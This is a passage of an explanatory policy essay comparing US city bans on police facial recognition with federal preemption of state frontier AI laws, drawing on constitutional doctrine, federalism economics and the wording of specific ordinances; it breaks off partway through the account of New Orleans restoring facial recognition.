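# Local bans and national preemption in governing risky AI: facial recognition, earlier technologies and frontier models

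## Who may ban a technology, and who may override the ban

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing images of faces. Starting with San Francisco in 2019, more than twenty US cities and counties and a few states barred their police from using it. A second dispute began in 2025, when the White House and members of Congress started trying to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence, including the most capable general-purpose models. The two technologies have little in common, but the constitutional process is much the same. A lower government restricts something it considers dangerous, and a higher one decides whether to let the restriction stand.

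### From a photograph to a name

A facial recognition search begins with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera or a photo from social media. Software compares it with a database of known faces, which determines who can come up as a match. New York City and Detroit searched only mug shots, as Lena Geraghty reported in *Facial Recognition Report* (2021), a guide for the National League of Cities. Lincoln, Nebraska, also searched driver's license photos, and at least 26 states let police do so. In those states, a search can return someone with no criminal record as a possible match.

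The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the software into three parts. A detector finds the face in the image and crops it. A feature extractor, now a neural network, turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then takes two templates and produces a similarity score, a single number for how alike the two faces are. Because no two photographs of a face are identical, the raw output is always a degree of similarity rather than a yes or no.

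A facial recognition search returns a ranked list of possible matches. The list's length depends on two settings, the number of candidates to return and the similarity threshold below which the software drops a candidate, according to the British National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). With no threshold, a search returns the most similar faces in the database even if the person in the photo is not there. The FBI's system returned between 2 and 50 candidates from a pool of over 30 million photos, according to *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

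A human reviewer then compares each candidate with the probe image. This step is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but reviewers can miss them. The National Academies give the example of a list of 50 wrong faces. If a reviewer accepts a wrong face only 1% of the time, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^50, or about 40%. In a 2017 test, only 7 of 57 trained forensic examiners judged all 20 pairs of photographs correctly, even though they had three months to do it.

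With posed, well-lit photographs, the best facial recognition algorithms of 2023 found the correct entry in a mug shot database of 12 million people in 99.9% of searches. Accuracy falls sharply when the subject is not cooperating with the photographer, as is usual in criminal investigations. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams for shoplifting based on a false match, which was, by Geraghty's account, the first known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States.

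Live facial recognition, by contrast, compares every face that passes a camera with a watchlist of people police want to find, and raises an alert when one seems to match, according to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* (2022), the official guidance for British forces. An officer then decides whether to act on the alert. The UK Home Office's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that, in tests, the system London's police use had an 89% chance of spotting a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert with 10,000 faces on the list. At that worst-case rate, there would be about ten false alerts if 60,000 people walked past the camera. The Home Office adds that the rate in practice has been far better. A search exposes people whose photos are in a database to the risk of a mistake, whereas live recognition exposes everyone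 who walks past the camera, so a legislature can sensibly forbid one and allow the other.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it, because legislators can specify a number more easily than they can define "capable". A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to them worldwide.

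Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins argue in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, that the economics of model development favor few producers and a very large market. A developer spends heavily up front on research and data centers, then serves each additional customer at fairly low cost, and it can build many products on one model. They conclude that model development is a national industry in a way that mortgage screening and self-driving taxis are not, even where those use AI.

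The feared harms from frontier models are also more severe and could reach farther. State bills on these models address the risk that one could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. The victim of a police department's misused face search is usually in or near the department's city, while a biological weapon made with a model's help could kill people who live far from both the developer and the legislature that regulated it.

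### Cities, states and Congress

American cities have no independent standing in the federal Constitution. They get their powers from their states, and some states give more than others. The strict view of those powers goes back to Judge John F. Dillon of the Iowa Supreme Court, who in 1868 described cities as "the mere tenants at will of the legislature". MTAS's *Dillon's Rule*, a guide for Tennessee municipalities, reprints his doctrine. Under it, a city has the powers that the state expressly grants, the powers necessarily implied by that grant, and the powers indispensable to the city's purposes. Courts resolve any reasonable doubt about whether a city has a power against the city.

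Under home rule, the opposite of Dillon's rule, the state gives its cities general authority to govern themselves, so a city council can act without first finding a statute that permits it, as the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Home Rule* (2024) explains. Many states mix the two. Tennessee's courts, for instance, still apply Dillon's rule but exempt cities that have adopted home rule.

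A state legislature may pass a law that overrides local ordinances on a subject, even in a home rule city. An Ohio textbook chapter, *Intergovernmental Relationships*, states that state officials may do this simply because they prefer a different policy. The League of Oregon Cities' *Home Rule and Its Limits* adds that federal statutes also displace city law. Either the state or the federal government might therefore undo a city's ban on facial recognition.

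Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Federal preemption of state law rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts preemption into a few types.

Express preemption is the easiest kind to recognize because Congress writes it into the statute. When Congress cut back federal regulation of airlines in 1978, it also barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services".

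Field preemption doesn't require an express preemption clause. Courts infer that federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that Congress left no room for state law. One such field is the registration of foreign nationals. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required them to register with the state and carry a state card, because federal law already had its own registration scheme. In 2012 the Court went further and struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to violate the federal registration requirement, so a state law in a preempted field can be struck down even when it agrees with federal law.

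Conflict preemption covers state laws that clash with federal law. In the Supreme Court's example, if federal law forbade selling avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbade selling them with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, and the state rule would give way. Courts also find a conflict when it is possible to obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to accomplish. This second test is much more flexible because judges have to decide what Congress's purpose was.

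Judges sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. They have applied this presumption inconsistently, as the Congressional Research Service documents, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies when a statute contains an express preemption clause. A federal AI law should therefore state how it affects state law.

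### Floors, ceilings and moratoria

Congress can also choose how much room to leave states and local governments. It can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that they may exceed. The federal hazardous waste statute, for example, expressly allows states and their subdivisions to impose stricter requirements than the federal ones.

A ceiling is a central rule that lower governments may not exceed. Food labels are an example. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own nutrition labeling bills, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single standard. Congress wrote tough rules and, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, gave states the power to enforce them but not change them.

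Courts can find that federal law bars stricter state rules even where Congress never said so. Federal car safety rules once let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, including airbags. A plaintiff argued under state law that Honda had been negligent in building a car without a driver's airbag. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the claim could not proceed, because federal regulators had wanted a mix of devices introduced gradually, and state liability would have forced all manufacturers to install airbags at once. In 2011 the Court allowed a similar claim against Mazda over rear seatbelts. The federal rule in that case had nearly the same form and also gave manufacturers a choice, but the Court did not think that preserving the choice had been an important goal.

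A moratorium on state laws temporarily bars states from making or enforcing them, with or without a national rule in their place. The AI proposal that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without supplying a federal replacement. Fu and Phillips-Robins regard that as a departure from past practice, in which Congress usually replaced state rules with a substantive federal rule. They also point to a constitutional limit, since the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; it must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved.

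### Why a city cannot give orders to the FBI

Federal officers work in every large American city, but local bans generally do not apply to them because a separate doctrine, intergovernmental immunity, bars states from directly regulating the federal government's operations.

In 2025 California required law enforcement officers out of uniform, including federal ones, to display identification. A trial judge declined to block the requirement because the federal government had not shown that it would interfere much with federal work. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed in April 2026. Judge Mark Bennett wrote in *United States of America v. State of California* (2026) that the trial judge had asked the wrong question, because a state law that directly regulates federal functions is void however small the burden, even if it is no stricter than federal law. States may still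 apply general rules to things any citizen might do, such as turning at a street corner. They also have more latitude to regulate federal contractors than the government itself, as long as they do not single out companies for doing business with it.

The ruling was preliminary, and the court found only that the law was "likely unconstitutional". In *Can States Prohibit Federal Law Enforcement from Masking on the Job?*, Bridget Lavender (2025) considers the related question of laws against masked officers unsettled and notes that courts would generally analyze city ordinances the same way as state laws. But a later court reached the same result on Virginia's mask law as the California ruling, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *Virginia Law Banning Law Enforcement Officer Masks Blocked as to ICE*, thinks it was right to. An ordinance that forbade FBI agents to run a face search would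 tell federal officers how to investigate, which looks very close to what the appeals court refused to allow. Cities that ban the technology have to assume that federal agencies within their borders will keep it. Someone could then get around a ban by obtaining the prohibited capability through a party the ban does not bind.

### Own use, private use and development

"Banning a technology" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in comparing facial recognition with frontier AI comes from running them together.

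A government can prohibit its own use of a tool, as most facial recognition bans do. A city that does this is instructing its own employees, so it needs no power over any business. The companies that make the software can still sell it to other cities.

A government can prohibit private use of facial recognition. Stores, landlords and stadiums scan faces too, and a rule for the police does not cover them. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reports that Erie County, New York, banned private companies from collecting biometric data after the grocery chain Wegmans used facial recognition. Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, lists proposed bans for public accommodations, residential buildings and city government. The limits on local power begin to matter here, because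 a county or city needs authority from its state to regulate private businesses.

A government can also restrict the development of a technology, and frontier AI rules are of this kind. Most of them stop well short of prohibition. The state bills that Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed in 2025 would mainly have required large developers to disclose information and protect whistleblowers, though New York's would also have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. These rules apply to companies that have customers everywhere and may have their offices and data centers in different states or countries.

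A city can stop its own police from using facial recognition and count that as a success even if every other city carries on, but a state that wants to prevent a catastrophe from a frontier model gains little from a rule that binds only some of the companies able to cause one. For deciding who should regulate those companies, the local bans on police use can supply evidence about whether local rules survive political pressure, whether the people they bind find workarounds, and whether other governments copy them. The bans involve almost no attempt to change what a developer builds. Older industries such as cars and nuclear power may provide better evidence about that, because states and Congress fought over rules for the makers themselves.

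## What economic theory predicts about local and national rules

Economists had schools, parks and pollution in mind, not police software or AI models, when they developed the theory of which level of government should make which rules. They usually compare letting each locality choose for itself with having a central government choose for everybody. Local choice is attractive mainly because people in different places want different things, and because one place's attempt at a rule can show others whether it works. Both advantages shrink when a rule has spillovers, meaning that it harms or benefits people outside the jurisdiction that made it.

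### When places want different things

The economist Wallace Oates formalized the point about differing wants in his 1972 decentralization theorem. The theorem covers decisions about how much of something to provide or how strictly to regulate it. If no locality's choice affects another, and doing the job centrally saves no money, then total welfare is at least as high when each locality picks its own level as when a central government picks one level for all. To prove this, let Wᵢ(x) be the welfare of locality i under a rule of strictness x, and let xᵢ be the strictness that suits it best. Then Wᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Wᵢ(x) for any x the central government picks, and summing over all localities gives the result. If the best rule differs between localities, at least one of them is worse off under a uniform rule than under its own.

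The Cato Institute argues that a carbon monoxide standard that is worth its cost in downtown Denver may be seriously wasteful in Montana. Wallis and Oates (1988) write in *Decentralization in the Public Sector* that smaller jurisdictions tend to have more similar residents, so a local rule can fit them more closely.

The theorem's weak spot is its assumption that the central government can only impose the same rule everywhere. The economist Koethenbuerger points out that this amounts to assuming the center does not respond to differences in what people want. If it did respond, it could copy the choices the localities would have made, and local control would have no advantage. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, defends the assumption as realistic, arguing that regions that got the less attractive version of a policy would try to block it and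 that the US Constitution reserves some matters to the states. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, think the assumption is plainly false. Britain is among the most centralized democracies, yet a 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes there in five years, including payments for staying in school in 15 areas and treatment sentences for minor drug offenses in four towns.

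In an example with invented numbers, City A would gain 10 units from a ban on police facial recognition because its residents care a great deal about surveillance, while City B would lose 6 because its residents care more about solving crimes.

| Rule | City A | City B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban in both cities | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Each city chooses | 10 | 0 | 10 |
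| Each city chooses, but B runs a share s of A's banned searches | 10(1 − s) | 0 | 10(1 − s) |

If A's ban holds, local choice yields a total gain of 10, compared with 4 under a uniform ban (A's gain of 10 minus B's loss of 6). But A's police may get around the ban, for example by asking B's police to run the search. If B runs half of the searches that A has banned, A keeps only half of its gain, or 5. A uniform ban prevents this. If B runs a share s of the banned searches, local choice yields 10(1 − s), so the uniform ban is better when s is above 0.6. More generally, if A gains a and B loses b, the uniform ban is better when s is above b/a. If B lost only 2, the threshold would be 0.2.

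A higher government could also override A's ban without replacing it, but that would return both cities to the first row, with a total of zero, which is worse than the uniform ban. If it forbids B to run searches for A but lets B run its own, it restores the full 10, assuming B gained nothing from searching for A. So A's use of B to get around its own ban is a fairly poor argument for banning the technology in B, and a much better one for a state rule against running such searches for another city.

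### When the harm crosses the border

With frontier models, the harm itself can spill across state borders. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. These numbers are again invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance of at least one disaster per year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A state rule that halves the risk at four of the developers reduces this to 1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.99, or about 3.0%. A national rule that also halves the risk at the fifth would reduce it to about 2.5%.

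The state rule thus achieves about four fifths of the national rule's reduction in risk. This result depends on the fifth developer being no more dangerous than the others. If that developer's own risk were 5%, the state rule would lower the total only from 8.7% to 6.9%. The result also depends on the other four staying within the state's reach. If one leaves, the total rises to about 3.5%, and if all four leave, the rule has no effect.

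How easily a developer can avoid a state's law depends on how the legislature writes it. If the law applies to companies with offices in the state, a developer can avoid it by moving those offices. A law that covers anyone who sells to the state's residents is harder to avoid, because the developer would have to give up those customers.

Even an effective rule may never pass, because a state legislature answers only to its own residents. Suppose a disaster would cost the country 1,000, a tenth of it in the state. Cutting the yearly risk from 4.9% to 3.0% saves the country an expected 19 or so a year, but the state's residents only about 2. If the rule costs them 5 a year, they are better off without it. This is the standard reason to expect local governments to provide too little of anything that benefits outsiders.

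State rules can also be too strict. A strict rule may raise prices or delay products for customers all over the country, and the state has little reason to count those costs either. Fu and Phillips-Robins base their case for central authority over national markets mainly on the argument that a state can neither determine nor take into account what its regulation costs everyone else. Theory therefore predicts that state rules on AI developers will tend to be too weak if more of the safety benefit than the cost falls outside the state, and too strict if more of the cost does.

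Resources' *Thinking About Environmental Federalism* sums up the usual advice, which is to give each task to the smallest jurisdiction that contains the relevant benefits and costs. That jurisdiction might be a city or a metropolitan area for a misused face search, but the area affected by a frontier model disaster may well be larger than the United States. The argument for moving frontier AI rules from the states to Congress therefore also supports moving them to an international body. The advice is only a rough guide, though, because Koethenbuerger shows that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central control.

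### Competition for firms

The best-known argument against leaving regulation to the states is the race to the bottom, which rests on employers' threat to relocate. All states would prefer strict standards, the argument goes, but each can attract employers by being a little laxer than its neighbors. The neighbors then loosen their own standards, and every state ends up with weak rules and no more employers than before. A federal floor prevents this because no state can go below it.

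In a 1992 article on environmental law, the law professor Richard Revesz disputed the argument that competition between states leads to a race to the bottom. A state that relaxes a pollution standard gains jobs, but its own residents breathe the dirtier air. If they accept that tradeoff, he argued, competition between states is no more harmful than competition between sellers of any other product. He also doubted that a federal floor would help even if there were a race. States that couldn't offer lax pollution rules could offer low taxes or lax workplace rules instead, so he argued that stopping the race would require centralizing nearly everything.

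Formal models have not settled whether local or national rules work better. In *Environmental Federalism*, Millimet (2014) reviews some models in which competition between jurisdictions has good results and others in which it has bad ones. The most optimistic is Charles Tiebout's, which depends on seven assumptions and in which households move to the town whose services they like best. In *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility*, Bloch and Zenginobuz (2015) vary how easily households can move. They find that easier movement favors centralization, partly because towns that compete for residents cut back on public goods.

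Revesz's reply works only if the people who get the jobs also get the pollution, and he treated pollution that crosses state lines as a separate problem. A state that hosts an AI developer gains the salaries and taxes, but most victims of a large disaster would probably live elsewhere, so his defense of competition doesn't cover that case. The race hardly arises for police use of facial recognition, because a police department can't move to a laxer city.

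### Brandeis's laboratory

The idea that states learn from each other's attempts became famous through a legal dispute about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma began requiring a license to manufacture and sell ice, which a state commission could refuse if existing plants met local needs. A man named Liebmann started building a plant in Oklahoma City without a license, and a licensed company that had invested $500,000 in the business there sued to stop him.

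The company lost in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), where a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that ice was an ordinary private business and that the license requirement mostly protected existing companies from competition. The majority also refused to uphold the law as an experiment, reasoning that a state may not give up "certain essentials of liberty" for the sake of experiments.

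Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, though he was unsure whether limiting entry into overbuilt industries was a good idea. "Whether that view is sound nobody knows," he wrote, and he thought the limits might do more harm than the problem they were meant to solve. He wanted Oklahoma to be allowed to find out, since one state could act as a laboratory and try something new "without risk to the rest of the country."

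This was reasonable for ice, because if the licenses made it expensive, Oklahomans paid the higher price. But people who quote the passage against federal preemption take it beyond what Brandeis argued. He was disagreeing with judges who wanted to strike down a state law under the Fourteenth Amendment, not with a Congress that wanted to replace it, and he said that both the states and the nation must have the power to experiment. He also did not explain why any state would volunteer to experiment first.

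### Waiting for someone else to go first

Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) began the formal work on that question. A politician who tries a new policy may lose an election if it fails, while politicians next door can wait and copy it if it succeeds. Cai and Treisman credit her with showing that local governments left to themselves free-ride on each other's experiments and wastefully duplicate them. According to Strumpf, the politicians in her model are rewarded for doing well relative to their neighbors but do not adjust their behavior to what those neighbors are about to do, a feature that later models added.

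*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) presents one of the most complete models of local policy experiments. Two districts each decide whether to run an experiment that costs k, succeeds with probability p, and is worth 1 if it succeeds. In the paper's numerical example, p is 1/3 and k is 1/4. A district on its own runs the experiment because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost of 0.25.

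The calculation changes if an identical district next door is already experimenting. If the neighbor succeeds, the first district can copy the result for free, so its own experiment matters only if it succeeds and the neighbor fails. The probability of that is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. This is less than 0.25, so the first district free-rides by waiting for the neighbor's result. But a success would have benefited both districts, so the experiment was worth 0.44 to the two of them together.

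Districts in the model also choose which policy to try. A district that wants its neighbor to experiment too can pick a policy the neighbor would hate to copy. How extreme that policy is depends on how much the two districts' tastes differ. The following results use the numbers above and assume that a district's loss from a policy is the square of the policy's distance from its favorite. Districts whose favorites are at least 0.5 apart try what they like. Between 0.24 and 0.5, both experiment, but each deliberately tries something more extreme than it wants. Below 0.24, only one experiments and the other waits. The two districts do best when their favorites are exactly 0.5 apart, so a pair with somewhat different tastes does better than a pair with identical ones.

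Callander and Harstad then add a central government whose only power is to pick one of the two policies at the end and impose it on both districts. If only one policy has succeeded, it picks that one. Otherwise it picks the one closer to the national median voter, whose views nobody knows in advance. Imposing one policy at that stage is wasteful, because it forces a district to give up a policy that suited it better. But the prospect of a national policy turns the earlier stage into a tournament, in which each district wants its own policy to be chosen. In the numerical example, this arrangement beats full local control when the districts' favorite policies are between 0.24 and 0.35 apart. It never does when experiments succeed at least half the time, because a district is too likely to succeed and still have to adopt the other's policy.

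Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this kind of federal guidance helps states work as policy laboratories and is not a power grab. That may be so, but the argument supports preemption only if states can experiment first and the national rule is one of theirs, because those conditions motivate states in the tournament. A moratorium on state laws prevents the experiments, while a federal standard written without regard to what states did removes their chance to shape the national rule.

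### When an experiment teaches something

A jurisdiction that adopts a rule first helps others only if they can learn from the result. The models include the conditions for this learning, mostly as assumptions.

Brandeis's condition that the effects stay local matters for fairness, since a state should not risk other people's safety. Cai and Treisman note that a central government may allow fewer experiments when some of them harm people in other states, and that blocking those should leave people better off. A state that attracts AI developers with weak rules is running this kind of experiment. Spillovers also make an experiment's results harder to interpret. If B's police run searches for A's police, crime in A may not change after the ban, and an observer could wrongly conclude that A's police never needed the technology.

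In Strumpf's model, policymakers observe a policy's true value plus random noise, so they learn more from several results than from one. Frontier AI disasters are too rare for policymakers to learn much this way. With the invented risks used earlier, the chance of five years without a disaster is about 78% with no rule and about 86% with the state rule, so five years without one would be almost no evidence that the law worked. Police searches are far more common than AI disasters, but wrongful arrests are also rare, or at least rarely come to light, and a single city may not have enough of them to show whether its policy works.

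Policy experiments are also worthwhile only if mistakes can be reversed. Suppose a new policy will either gain 10 a year or lose 10 a year, with equal odds, and one year is enough to find out which. Its expected gain in the first year is zero. It is still worth trying, because in the second year the government can keep it if it worked and drop it if it didn't, for an expected gain of 5. In Strumpf's model, the value of an experiment comes from this ability to act on the result. If the loss continues whatever the government does, the expected gain in the second year is also zero, and there is no reason to try the policy. A city council can repeal a facial recognition ban if burglaries go unsolved, but a legislature that tried going without AI safety rules could not undo a catastrophe by passing them afterward.

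The laboratory idea assumes that a policy's results in one place help predict its results in another. Cai and Treisman call this assumption fundamental, though they need only a weak version of it, in which success in one place makes success elsewhere more likely. The cities that banned facial recognition chose to do so, and they may be the ones whose residents disliked it most or whose police needed it least. A ban might have different effects in a city that had to be forced to adopt it.

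Finally, governments can learn from each other's policies only if they examine the results. The models mostly assume that every government can see the others' payoffs. Real governments have to keep records, publish them and read each other's, and they can copy a law without doing any of this. Strumpf retells a story about a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors. He also cites a survey in which state legislators evaluated other states' policies before proposing their own, so states do not always copy blindly.

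When districts can easily see and copy each other's successes, they are more tempted to wait for someone else to experiment. Callander and Harstad find that two districts can both be better off when copying works imperfectly, because each then has more reason to run its own experiment. Payments are a better remedy in their model: if the district that copies pays the district that innovated enough, both reach the best possible outcome without a central government. Federal grants to the first states to try a policy, on condition that they publish the results, would be a crude version of this.

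A state law on frontier models fails several of these conditions as a test of whether regulation prevents catastrophes. Other states and Congress could still learn from it, within a year or two, whether developers publish the required documents, what compliance costs, whether state officials understand what they receive, and whether any developers leave the state. Those results are frequent and visible, and a legislature can correct most mistakes by amending the law.

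### Where the models disagree

The models contradict each other on some questions, including whether a federation with many members should leave experiments to them. Strumpf finds that having more local governments strengthens the case for central experimentation, because each has more neighbors whose experiments it can wait for, and Cai and Treisman agree. But Callander and Harstad conclude that local control is always better than central government as they model it once the number of districts reaches 1/p, where p is an experiment's chance of success. With fifty states, that covers any experiment with at least a 2% chance of success.

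Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about what the central government can do. In Cai and Treisman's model, it can order different trials in different places, whereas in Callander and Harstad's it can only impose a single policy at the end. The two papers also address different questions, since Cai and Treisman mainly count experiments, while Callander and Harstad ask which system leaves people better off.

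Strumpf also disagrees with Cai and Treisman about how much local policies will vary. Strumpf expects local governments to try different policies when several are available, because each learns more from trying something new than from repeating what a neighbor is doing. Cai and Treisman expect them all to pick the one that looks most promising. Cai and Treisman also worry that a central government will experiment too much, while many writers worry that it will experiment too little. They reason that a national politician needs to win only a majority of districts, so he can try risky policies on the rest.

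These models can't predict how a particular Congress will behave. They generally assume that the central government acts to pursue some goal, such as welfare or votes, but Congress often does nothing. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that states may step in when gridlock makes national action implausible, sometimes in the hope of forcing Congress to act. In that situation, the 3.0% yearly risk under the example's state rule should be compared with the actual alternative, 4.9%, rather than with the 2.5% that a national rule would achieve.

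Whether a city's ban is worth having depends heavily on s, the share of banned searches that someone else runs. Theory alone cannot determine s, because it depends on whether the ban forbids officers only to run a search themselves or also to ask for one, and on what police do when a neighboring department offers to help.

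## What the facial recognition bans prohibited and how long they lasted

The city bans on facial recognition all prohibit officers from running a search themselves. Whether a ban also prohibits them from asking someone else to run one depends on its verbs and on its exceptions for information received from outside. In a city whose police have always sent their photographs to a state or county agency, a ban that allows such requests would not change what the police do.

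### Obtain, access, request, use

San Francisco's ban, passed in May 2019, makes it unlawful for a city department to obtain, retain, access or use facial recognition. By December the city had to loosen it. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets departments buy and keep products with built-in facial recognition that they cannot delete, which would include many phones, if the product has another essential use and nobody uses the feature.

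The ordinance leaves it unclear whether officers may ask another agency to run a facial recognition search for them. The ban covers facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", along with any information obtained from it. Read literally, this does not cover a search that a state analyst runs on the state's own computers. But the ordinance excuses a department for receiving results by accident only if it did not request them, and this condition would be pointless if departments were free to ask.

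Oakland was much stricter. Its first ban, in 2019, already covered systems that other police agencies owned, as Biometric Update reported in *Oakland moves closer to banning local agency use of facial recognition*. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) kept "request" on the list of forbidden acts and extended the ban to voice recognition and software that predicts crime. If city staff receive a face match they did not request, they must report the incident to the city's privacy commission and destroy every copy, unless the law requires them to keep evidence that could clear a suspect.

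The Minneapolis City Council's *Ordinance No. 2021-006* (2021) forbids the city to knowingly request, acquire or use information from facial recognition. Minneapolis police used to get facial recognition searches through the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office, and the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis passes restrictive ban on facial recognition use by police, others* describes the ban as broad enough to end that. The ordinance also forbids contracts that would help another party develop or improve the technology, which is the closest these laws come to restricting what a company builds.

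Boston's officers may use a face match in a specific investigation as long as no city official generated or requested it. The Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) shows that a committee added this condition shortly before the ban passed. Under the first draft, an officer could arguably have asked another agency for a search and used the result. Boston police can still follow up tips from agencies that use the software, as Built In noted in *Boston Police Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition Software*.

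Virginia's ban used the weakest verbs. The Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorization of use by local law-enforcement agencies* (2021) did not let local police "purchase or deploy" the technology unless a statute expressly allowed it. It did not mention requesting searches, and it did not apply to the State Police.

| Law | Who is bound | Forbidden acts | Another agency's results | Remedy |
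|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | City departments | Obtain, retain, access, use | Excused only if unrequested and logged | Court order, after 30 days to correct |
| Boston, 2020 | City officials and contractors | Obtain, retain, possess, access, use | Usable if the city did not request them | Court order and legal fees |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | City bureaus | Acquire, evaluate, use; request information | Unusable once the bureau learns their source | Court order, after 30 days to correct |
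| Portland, Oregon, 2021 | Private businesses open to the public | Use | Not addressed | Damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater |
| New Orleans, 2020 | City officials and agencies | Obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, use | Usable if the city neither requested nor knew of the search | Unclear at passage |
| Oakland, 2021 | City and its staff | Obtain, retain, request, access, use | Staff must destroy them | Court order, damages of at least $1,000, legal fees |
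| Minneapolis, 2021 | City departments and staff | Acquire, obtain, retain; request or use information | Unusable once staff learn their source | Court order, after 30 days to correct |
| Virginia, 2021 | Local and campus police | Purchase, deploy | Not addressed | None stated |

Most of the other exceptions are routine. Cities typically let employees unlock phones with their faces, use social media and run software that blurs faces in footage before the city releases it. Boston's police asked for wording that would let them keep BriefCam, a video search program, with its face recognition turned off. Minneapolis also allows facial recognition at the doors of workplaces closed to the public, if employees can opt out.

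Some councils gave themselves a way to relax or lift their bans later. In Minneapolis, a department can apply for a new exception, and the council can grant it after a public hearing if it fits the ordinance's goals on discrimination and privacy. In Santa Cruz, California, *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the city code lets the council lift the ban if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that using it will not perpetuate bias.

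### What a person could do about a violation

Someone whose face the police searched illegally would gain little by suing in most of these cities. In San Francisco, Minneapolis and Portland, that person must first notify the city and give it 30 days to correct the violation. A department that ran one forbidden search could presumably avoid a lawsuit by deleting the result. Boston lets anyone go straight to court and makes the city pay the winner's legal fees, but only Oakland's ordinance guarantees the person who was searched a minimum payment.

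Boston and Minneapolis also exclude illegally obtained matches as evidence, but only in proceedings under the city's own jurisdiction. Felony trials are held in state courts, so neither ordinance would by itself keep a match from a jury. Employees who violate the ordinances face discipline in Minneapolis, and discipline up to dismissal in Boston and Oakland. All of these remedies apply only if someone discovers the search.

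Portland treated private businesses more severely than its own bureaus. The City of Portland's *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus* allows a person injured by a violation by a city bureau, such as the police department, to seek only a court order. The city's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, which applies to places such as grocery stores and hotels, also allows the person to recover actual damages or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

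Neither Portland ordinance applies to the county, the transit agency or the public schools. The council told its staff to work with those bodies so that residents "do not develop a false sense of security".

### Two years of adoption

About 18 cities had passed bans by the end of 2020. Five more followed in 2021, and none did in 2022 or 2023. New Orleans repealed its ban, which leaves about 22. Counts vary a little because some cities restricted the technology without quite banning it. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* put the number at 17 in February 2021 and reported that officials in six of those cities acknowledged that police could still get access through loopholes.

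The bans clustered geographically. Boston was the sixth municipality in Massachusetts to pass one, after Springfield, Cambridge, Northampton, Brookline and Somerville. The ACLU of Massachusetts estimated in *Boston becomes largest city East Coast ban face surveillance* that the six bans covered more than a million people. The South had very few bans, and New Orleans was the second city there to pass one, after Jackson, Mississippi, according to the ACLU of Louisiana (2020).

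Many of the 2020 bans came in the months after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, when city councils were unusually willing to overrule their police departments, though in some places that willingness did not last. Portland's council, citing the concerns of Black, Indigenous and other residents of color, declared an emergency so that its ban on city use could take effect immediately.

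### New Orleans restores one verb

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020 by 6 votes to 1. A month earlier, The Lens, a local news site, had revealed that city police were using facial recognition despite years of denials. The department had no software of its own, and its detectives sent photographs to the Louisiana State Police and the FBI. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* describes emails that showed a formal system for making these requests. The police superintendent told the council he had not known about it.

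He and some council members wanted to postpone the vote until the department had written a policy. Councilman Jason Williams, who had drafted the ordinance with a local activist group, and his colleague Helena Moreno replied that the city should ban the technology until a policy existed or the software improved. So some of the ban's supporters were already open to ending it.

Murders in New Orleans had recently fallen to their lowest level in decades when the council passed the ban. In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, the highest rate of any American city, Myers reported in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. In February 2022 Councilman Eugene Green introduced an ordinance, written by Mayor LaToya Cantrell's administration, that would have allowed all four technologies the city had banned. The Lens reported that a majority of the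 council's criminal justice committee opposed it. Green then proposed a narrower version that restored facial recognition and cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to intercept calls and data.

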